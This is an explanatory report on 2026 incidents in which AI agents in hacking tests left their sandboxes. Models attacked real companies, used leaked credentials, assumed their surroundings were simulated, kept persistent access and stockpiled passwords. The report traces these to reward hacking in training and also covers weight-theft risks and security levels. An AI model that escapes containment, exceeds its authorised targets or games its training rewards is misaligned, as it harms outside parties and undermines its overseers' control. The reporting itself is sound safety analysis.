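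Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered that it might be about to upload malicious software to the real PyPI. It wrote that this would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was probably simulated. To test how reasonable that conclusion was, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately. They judged that 79% of it pointed to a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after about 1% of its actions.

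That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The other copies saw each item without the context of the run, in which Anthropic had told the model it was offline. Being told that is a good reason to read ambiguous evidence differently, even if the claim turns out to be false.

In a second, more worrying experiment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, this time with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by that route. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish the software.

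Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When Anthropic added a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

Belief in a simulation cannot explain all four incidents. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users. When Anthropic paused the run at various points to question it, the model usually said it had permission to attack, but it always conceded that it had none when asked who had given it. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and treated the machines it found as part of the exercise. At OpenAI, at least one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised, but continued.

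The internal research model had looked more reassuring because it stopped by itself, and in July Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might be responding more appropriately. But when the company reran the episode from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in some of the other reruns, but Anthropic seems to have been lucky that the model stopped when it did in the original run.

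### How often Claude repeats the behaviour

To see whether other models would behave similarly, Anthropic built simulated hacking tests that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. It counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

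These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the tests used another AI model to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated when they were real.

A second set of tests used ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 trying in 70% of runs, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this.

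### Tests with internet access switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations.

In ten of AISI's 122 runs of the test, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, according to figures quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. This does not establish that Mythos 5 was more prone to such actions, because the counts also depend on how many runs each model had. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. In the technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), AISI says that the attempts failed and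 that it knows of no real-world harm.

AISI intentionally gave the agents internet access, and it disabled some of the developers' safeguards to see what the models could do. According to Out-Law, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The agents went beyond the exercise, which AISI had not meant to involve real people, but they did not escape from a sealed environment. A laboratory that gives a hacking agent internet access cannot rely on it to infer the limits of an exercise.

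### Tasks with no honest solution

Impossible or broken tasks are the most consistent feature of these incidents. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

A better model might solve some of the 198 tasks, but a very hard task can have the same effect as an impossible one. OpenAI rarely saw its agents give up. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the message board. For this test, OpenAI had let some of them work much longer than its products allow.

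At Anthropic, the internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 had both lost their targets. Opus 4.7 had made more than 1,800 unsuccessful moves before it found the real company. Mythos 5 is a less certain example, because Anthropic does not know whether the test's designers intended publishing the software to be the solution.

A working way to give up might have prevented some of this. When Anthropic reran the internal research model's test with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's machine after trying to give up eight times with a command that did not work.

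### Cheating that training rewarded

Impossible tasks explain why agents looked for another route, but not why they broke into companies, since people given impossible tasks do not usually do that. OpenAI and Anthropic both trace part of the behaviour to reward hacking during training. If a model cheats on a training task and the scoring program does not detect it, training reinforces the cheating along with any skill involved.

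OpenAI found examples when it reviewed its training records. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Over a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly cheated in this way and probed the systems around them. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but agents shared more significant information. OpenAI thinks this communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams.

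Anthropic had seen warning signs several months before its incidents came to light. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, it noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and changed the tasks.

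By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks with their simulated computers and scoring programs) faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their chain of thought. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning, which would make monitoring less useful. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

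Anthropic later found that the freeze had missed some faulty environments, which stayed in training too long because staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To study the effects of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. All 80 were real training environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found vulnerable. Anthropic then tested the model in simulations where another AI model supplied the results of its actions. In these simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked both its developer's systems and those of outsiders. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a scoring program, gave advice on making biological weapons.

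Anthropic also built a simplified imitation of the attack on Hugging Face that included a message board. The model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of Anthropic's eight ordinary models, including Mythos 5, did so in any run.

The experiment is good evidence that heavy exposure to faulty environments can make a model willing to attack outside systems. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because it concentrated faults that would be much rarer in a normal training run and the attacks took place in simulations. Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause of its own incidents. When it looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found milder forms in about 2% to 3% of training episodes, but they did not become more common as training went on.

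Anthropic found one rare pattern in training that resembles the Mythos 5 incident. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and reasoned that this was acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer or a website. In one case, the model paid with a colleague's credit card. Some of the tasks had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. The websites were in fact simulated, but a model that trains mostly in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

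One of Anthropic's decisions probably made Mythos 5 behave worse. The company had developed environments in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. Anthropic released the second version, which did slightly worse in alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. There was also some weak evidence that the new environments made the model lazy.

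Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and finished training it with a wider range of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the new version scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

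## What happens after a leak, and where the comparison with pathogens fails

No known AI laboratory leak has come close to causing a catastrophe. Several more things would have to go wrong after a leak for it to cause one, and these differ depending on whether people have taken the model or the model is acting on its own.

### What a thief would need

Leading models are too big for a home computer, so a thief who wants to run a stolen one needs specialised chips, or the money to rent them, and somebody who can get the software working. That would stop many amateurs but not a well-organised gang or a government. Running costs are low by comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long simulated hacking attempt, at advertised prices, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the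 last two being Chinese open-weight models.

The safeguards also have to be missing or removable, and the evidence that they would be is strong. Stolen weights come without the developer's filters and monitoring, and AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply just by asking again a few times. Claude's refusal training may be harder to undo than DeepSeek's, but nobody has found a way to make such training permanent.

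The thief, or whoever gets the model next, must then want to kill a great many people, and the model must help them do it. Few people want this. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attempts by individuals or very small groups to start an epidemic. It assumes that fewer than one in a million of those able to make a suitable virus would try in a given year. AI could increase the number of people able to do this. It might help them find a dangerous virus, learn the laboratory skills to make it, or plan the attack without getting caught.

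It is less clear how much today's models help. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That result justifies caution but does not prove that the models would help. Adler's *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) takes the danger seriously but acknowledges that getting the materials might be a bigger obstacle than the science.

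*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A stolen model could supply much of the skill and knowledge, and might save time, but it would not supply a laboratory or trustworthy accomplices.

Hacking needs no laboratory, and the evidence that models help with it is better. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far through it as Claude Opus 4.5 did. However, nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

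Finally, the victims' defences have to be weak enough. Many probably are, at least against hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of the newer GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

People disagree about whether defenders can keep up. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has far more technical staff to spare than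 most hospitals.

A capable group could probably run a stolen model without its safeguards and use it to break into poorly defended systems. No one has shown that this could lead to a million deaths, or that a model would get an attacker past the practical obstacles to a biological attack.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can update the filters, ban a user or switch the model off. None of these measures affects a copy on somebody else's computer. Zhang and AISI make this point about weights that developers publish on purpose, but it also applies to stolen weights that have spread. If a thief keeps the weights private, the police might seize them, but they could not be sure that no other copy existed.

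Open-weight models keep improving, so a stolen model gives the thief a special advantage only until anyone can download one as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), gives the latest estimate of the lag. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that had first matched its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

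Other estimates are a little longer, especially for hacking.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The two findings are compatible because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in hacking that April, and AISI did not claim that open-weight models would match them on the usual schedule.

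All these figures start from the date a closed model became public, so they understate the lead of a model stolen before its release. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. If open-weight models remain about three months behind, a model stolen six weeks before its release would stay ahead of them for about four and a half months after the theft.

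How much a thief benefits from those months depends on the thief's goal. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everybody else gets similar tools. A thief who wants to exploit unknown software flaws has to act during that time, and a leak makes the attack possible sooner. Somebody who expects to spend two years building a biological weapon gains much less from a few months' head start and could wait for an open-weight model.

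### What a model acting on its own would need

A model that acts without human help needs computers to run on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran commands on other companies' machines, but there is no evidence that the weights left OpenAI, so OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping the test. In laboratory tests, some models have broken into vulnerable computers, copied a model's weights onto them and started working replicas, which then attacked further computers. Doing this with a leading model would be harder because its weights take longer to transfer and it needs much better hardware. No known incident has involved a model setting itself up outside its developer's control.

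The model also needs money or access to other people's systems. Of the steps described here, gaining access has the strongest evidence: OpenAI's agents found working passwords in public data and used them to get more. There is little evidence that a model could earn enough to rent a data centre. Claude Mythos 5 looked for money, but only to pay for a phone number.

Next, the model has to keep going when people try to stop it. The evidence here is mixed. According to OpenAI, one of its agents created a lasting user account on the company's software service in June, and agents installed add-ons that let them keep running commands there. In July another agent broke into an application on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base for later attacks. These agents kept their access so that they could finish a task. The incident did not show them resisting an attempt to switch them off, which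 would be a further step.

The last link is a harmful aim, and the incidents offer little evidence of one. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, a petty aim that no longer matters once the test is over. But a model may hurt people without wanting to, simply by pursuing another aim and disregarding the damage. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. That is more worrying than ordinary cheating, because such access is useful for almost any aim.

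The two chains can also combine if somebody steals a model, rents computers for it and tells it to attack. The model would not need to form a harmful aim or find its own hardware, and the person would not need to be a skilled hacker. OpenAI warns in its technical report that attackers may adopt groups of agents like the ones in its own incident, and it expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities soon. This combination seems a more plausible route to serious harm than a model acting alone.

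### Testing the comparison

An infected person can spread a virus without meaning to, but model weights spread when somebody copies them, so in this respect the comparison with pathogens fails for weight leaks. It could hold for containment failures, because a running model might one day copy itself from machine to machine, though so far this has happened only in tests.

Neither a virus nor a published file can be recalled, but the comparison understates how long a leak of model weights can last. The SARS outbreak in Beijing stopped after the authorities quarantined hundreds of people and the last patients had recovered or died without infecting anyone else. A copy of a model's weights remains usable for as long as someone keeps it. Containment failures are easier to end than outbreaks while the model is still running on the developer's machines, because the developer can switch it off.

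The comparison also holds for how long leaks go unnoticed. The pathogen escapes took between about a week and about a year to detect. OpenAI noticed its agents eight days after they broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic learned of its incidents only when it searched hundreds of millions of old records. Biologists rarely have such records, and they can't go back and check the air that left a laboratory. A weight leak may be harder to discover than a pathogen escape, because a careful theft causes no illnesses that would reveal it.

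The comparison with pathogens fails here because a leading model needs expensive chips, most of which sit in data centres whose owners could cut off a customer, while a pathogen needs only hosts, and there are billions of them. This difference is reassuring, but it is shrinking. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A thief cannot easily shrink a stolen model to that size, but may not need to if a small open-weight model will soon do the same work.

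Software fixes resemble vaccines in that both protect against a particular threat and leave people exposed if they arrive too late, but the comparison is a poor guide to how quickly society could respond. A fix can reach millions of machines within days, much faster than a new vaccine could reach as many people. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the weakness was, as the Firefox test demonstrated, a risk that vaccines do not carry.

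The comparison with pathogens fails mostly because people will try to steal AI models. A leading model is worth a great deal to competitors, criminals and intelligence agencies, who will put more effort into getting it as it becomes more valuable. People have stolen pathogens too, and the American rules on dangerous ones cover theft as well as accidents, but none of the escapes described above involved theft. The theft of industrial or military secrets is therefore a better comparison for weight leaks than a laboratory accident.

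Another difference is that a pathogen in a freezer stays much the same, while an AI company replaces its best model with a more capable one every few months. The comparison therefore fails in this respect for ordinary laboratories, but it works fairly well for gain-of-function research, which deliberately produces pathogens with new abilities.

Unlike some pathogens, a stolen AI model becomes less dangerous with age. The H1N1 influenza virus was more dangerous in 1977 than it would have been in 1957, because a generation had grown up without immunity to it. A stolen model from 20 years ago would pose little threat, because better models would be free to download and defenders would have had two decades to prepare.

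### Warnings that nobody acted on

The closest parallel is that people noticed problems before both accidents. At Pirbright, people had known about the damaged pipes for years. At OpenAI, one team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and the on-call staff let the hacking test continue after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

In both cases somebody had noticed the fault, but the people who could have acted either did not know about it or did not see what it could lead to. Either kind of laboratory would have been safer if one person had been responsible for following up each warning.

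This parallel looks stronger in hindsight than it is. Investigators search for missed warnings after every disaster and usually find some, but they seldom count the worn pipes that never leaked or the alerts that led to no harm. The two cases are good evidence of how an escape can happen, but not of how often an ignored warning leads to one.

### A pathogen does not look for a way out

If Merial had replaced its pipes in time, the virus would not have escaped, because a virus does not search for another way out. After OpenAI repaired its software service in early July, however, agents found another way onto the internet within about a day of the tests restarting. Some of the model's training also happened while the old message board existed, so clearing the board did not remove whatever the model had learned from it.

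The largest difference between a leak from an AI laboratory and one from a pathogen laboratory is that a leaked AI system could plan how to get past safeguards. It could read technical documentation, try one method after another, and leave notes for later AI systems. Viruses can evolve to get past a vaccine, but they can't plan.

A second barrier adds less protection against AI agents than against a pathogen. Suppose a laboratory has two barriers, each of which fails by chance once in a hundred times. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail together about once in 10,000 times. That estimate is reasonable for a germ drifting through a building, but much too optimistic for thousands of agents that search both barriers for flaws and tell each other what they find. Containment then depends on whether any of them can find a route through both.

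Not every AI incident involved such a search. Anthropic and its partner had accidentally left the internet connection open, so Claude did not have to break out. That is much closer to the CDC's anthrax mistake, except that Claude went on to pick a target.

### Why the accident rates do not carry over

Biologists have been counting laboratory accidents for much longer, but their accident rate seems to be a poor guide to the rate in AI laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. At that rate, ten AI laboratories would together have an average of one accident every 50 years. OpenAI and Anthropic alone disclosed at least five containment failures between July and September 2026.

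A higher rate would not solve the problem, because the rate for AI is not stable. Biologists can pool several years of records because people, gloves and cabinets change slowly. A new AI model may be better at escaping than the last one, or less likely to try. The rate of weight leaks also depends on how badly somebody wants the model. If an intelligence agency has only recently become interested in a company's models, the company's record of never losing one is little evidence of how it would fare against that agency.

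It is also unclear what to count as one failure, because failures come in clusters. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, but four of the six involved the same model attacking the same company. At OpenAI, about 700 agents joined in a single attack. Dividing break-ins by runs therefore gives a false impression of precision. Most of the runs Anthropic reviewed also gave the model no particular reason to leave its sandbox, so they are weak evidence of what it would do when a task was broken.

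Estimates of the harm an accident would cause do not carry over either. Lipsitch and Inglesby could use past influenza pandemics to estimate how many people an escaped virus might infect. Past AI leaks can't support a similar estimate, because none has gone far enough along either chain.

Risk estimates are unreliable even among specialists in pathogens. Righetti cites the example of Fouchier and Klotz, who used similar models of laboratory accidents and reached vastly different conclusions. Their step-by-step method still works for AI, but the estimates have to come from evidence about AI, and developers would need to revisit them with every new model.

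## How laboratories protect model weights

Nobody can take back model weights once they have spread, so most of the protection has to be in place before they leave the laboratory. RAND's security levels grade that protection by the strongest attacker it should stop.

### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, software updates | Not specified |
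| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive activity, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | One central store, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, integrity tests for employees | 4 |
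| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, only extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

Each of RAND's security levels includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND asks for more layers of protection at the higher levels because leading states know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, and any single layer may contain one.

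RAND doesn't claim that any level makes theft impossible. A system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

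In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5. Some of the necessary products did not exist, some measures could take years, and a company would probably need help from the national security agencies.

A non-profit called the SL5 Task Force is trying to make SL5 available sooner. It wants laboratories to have the option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. Its first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), therefore concentrates on things that nobody can add at short notice, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit either company to it.

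In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that the American government should lead the work. Nevo writes that no existing data centre can both make full use of the best AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. Building one that can would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo proposes that the government own it and run it with private partners, starting with a small pilot site that could run models but not train them.

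### The measures and the routes they close

The simplest way to make theft harder is to let fewer people and programs read the weights. Most researchers need to run experiments on a model but don't need to copy it, so a laboratory can give them software that runs the experiment and returns only the results. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access should fall to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues would also restrict programs, so that the machines holding the weights run only code that the laboratory has tested and approved in advance.

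Limits on outgoing data are a defence against a thief who has already got in. If the hardware capped a connection at one megabit per second, stealing a two-terabyte model over it would take about six months instead of a few hours, but the connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of the model's answers every second. However, a company with hundreds of millions of users would need many such connections, and each would give a thief another route for copying the model. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

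A thief who controlled a server might also disguise pieces of the weights as answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outgoing answers came from the model, with the aim of making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Anthropic has built a prototype of a related check, mainly to detect whether somebody has secretly altered a model.

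Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. The panel that Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 ranked confidential computing fourth among all AI security priorities and a tamper-proof device built specifically to hold weights eighth.

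Weaknesses in the chips also make model weights harder to protect. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on another processor in the same machine to keep intruders out of their memory, and manufacturers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. A program might also leak data by combining individually permitted operations. New security features take years to design, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to persuade chipmakers now.

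Laboratories can guard against insiders by separating duties, so that no one person can copy the weights or change who has access to them. A bribed employee would then need an accomplice, and vetting makes the laboratory less likely to hire either of them. The draft SL5 standard has five tiers of staff, from those who need only a basic background check to those who face interviews, close monitoring and restrictions after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help. Nevo thinks employment law may have to change, and cites American nuclear regulation as a precedent.

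Supplier checks cover everything the laboratory didn't make. At SL3, RAND recommends that a company monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. The draft SL5 standard calls for inspections for counterfeit or altered parts. It also requires two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites, so that a hidden flaw in one would not expose the data. Training data is harder to inspect. It can contain hidden attacks, and according to the draft, current detection methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

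Securing the weights is only part of protecting a model, because suppliers' staff can misuse the model without taking them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. The contractors had used Anthropic's models for things other than their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, running without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

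Finally, a laboratory can pay people to attack it. RAND recommends outside reviews starting at SL2. At SL3, it recommends an elite external team that can read the company's code and pose as a malicious employee. At SL4, it calls for regular attempts to steal the weights. Private testers can't fully imitate a state, so Nevo proposes quarterly test attacks led by the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA.

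Strength in one of these measures doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent encryption of the main copy doesn't protect a spare copy that a researcher leaves on a poorly protected machine.

### Anthropic's hardening drive

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026, the month it announced Mythos Preview, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The model was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and the company was using so many AI agents internally that its usual methods of controlling access could not keep up.

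The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic cut the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. Standing access is permanent permission, as opposed to permission for one particular job. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a program can send data out only if somebody has approved the connection. Internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

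These are sensible changes, and few companies would stop most product work to make them. But blocking outgoing traffic and limiting standing access are fairly standard security practices, so it is a little alarming that a leading laboratory was still introducing them in 2026. Anthropic's description gives no figures for how many accounts lost or kept access.

The drive also delayed more ambitious work. Anthropic had planned to finish a first study of isolated networks by 15 May. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could concentrate on the general hardening. By then it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

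Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on 19 October that the company had built prototypes and was using them to measure how much productivity it would lose. The company had given physical security less attention than planned. It expects to run some models in isolated environments soon, and aims to complete "a strong majority" of a longer list of improvements by July 2027.

### What companies have promised

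Anthropic's earlier policy required that weights be "highly protected" against non-state attackers once a model reached ASL-3, and Anthropic still promises at least that much protection. In the July 2026 version, it says that developers will probably need something close to SL4 for models that could stand in for the rare experts who can design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of whole research teams. Anthropic recommends this to the industry but does not commit to reaching SL4 unless its competitors do too.

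Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as early as the beginning of 2027, but the deadline for its hardening list is July. It expects to have met most of its goals by the time such a model exists, but its schedule leaves little room for delay.

Nevo harshly criticized the second versions of two rivals' frameworks, both now more than a year old. Google DeepMind set different security levels for different capabilities, and planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. According to Nevo, OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

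Matching security to capability generally makes sense, because costs rise steeply from one level to the next and applying SL4 to every model would waste most of the effort. It is harder to justify only SL2 for a model that could help cause mass casualties. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in the class of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop, so DeepMind's plan would have left the model exposed to some of the people most likely to want it for that purpose.

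Several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, publish the weights of leading models. RAND points out that guarding copies of a file anyone can download has no value. Security still matters before publication and for any model the developers decide not to release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover all of risk management, including weight security, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

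Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which leaves them free not to act, and that some had weakened earlier commitments without explaining why. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complained that Anthropic, under its rewritten policy, promises to make a good argument that its releases are safe but also decides what counts as a good argument.

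### The case against very high security

The most obvious drawback of stronger security is slower research. RAND expects SL4 to reduce convenience and productivity much more than SL3. At SL5, staff could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Training a model across several sites might become impossible, because the draft standard would require large data transfers between them to travel on encrypted drives.

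Better tools would recover some of the lost time. RAND argues that a well-designed interface lets many people work with a model while very few can copy it. Nevo instead proposes developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them, and says that having the option does not in itself slow AI development. That is true of work done by government agencies with public money, but less true inside a laboratory, where preparing for high security takes engineers away from other work, as Anthropic's security drive did.

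Competition makes companies reluctant to pay for security, because a laboratory that invests heavily in it may fall behind one that does not. The laboratory also bears only part of the harm if a thief misuses its model. Nevo cites these incentives to argue for government involvement. Gekker and colleagues' panel evidently saw the same problem, because it ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance, partly to fund measures that no company could justify commercially.

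A laboratory that published its defences in detail would help attackers, so Anthropic leaves some details out of its public roadmap. But secrecy can also hide weak defences. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay confidential, which is one reason they favour independent audits over full publication.

High security could also concentrate power. If only a few dozen people can use a very capable model, and nobody outside can see what they do with it, they may gain an advantage over everyone else. Defences against theft do not restrain the head of the company. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". As with SL4, it recommends these for the whole industry and has not promised to adopt them alone. Its own plan is to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027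 and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. This would help only if the people at the top could not switch the monitoring off.

In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) argues that trusted developers should provide open-weight models as well as hosted ones, because people might otherwise rely on malicious models. Open weights would also make users less dependent on a few companies. This is a reasonable remedy for models that are safe to publish, but it can't help with a model so dangerous that it needs SL5.

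The remaining objection is that guarding weights achieves little if a rival is about to release a similar model. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of the same name, a security blogger complained that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users while "equally capable models like GLM 5.3 roam free". "Equally capable" is probably an exaggeration, since Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. But if the lead is only a few months, expensive security provides only that much protection.

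Those months are useful when defenders use them to fix software, but they probably don't justify spending tens of billions of dollars on every new model. The case for SL5 rests instead on models that can do AI research by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a laboratory that is close to having such a model. A state that stole one could use it to build better models, so its advantage might grow instead of fading. How much to spend therefore depends heavily on how soon one expects automated research and how much it would speed up progress.

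Guarding the weights alone would not be enough, because a rival could steal the methods used to make them. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues extend SL5 protection to valuable research and software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think laboratories can substantially reduce the risk of such theft. Many of the basic measures are ordinary good practice that leading developers may already follow.

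### What outsiders can verify

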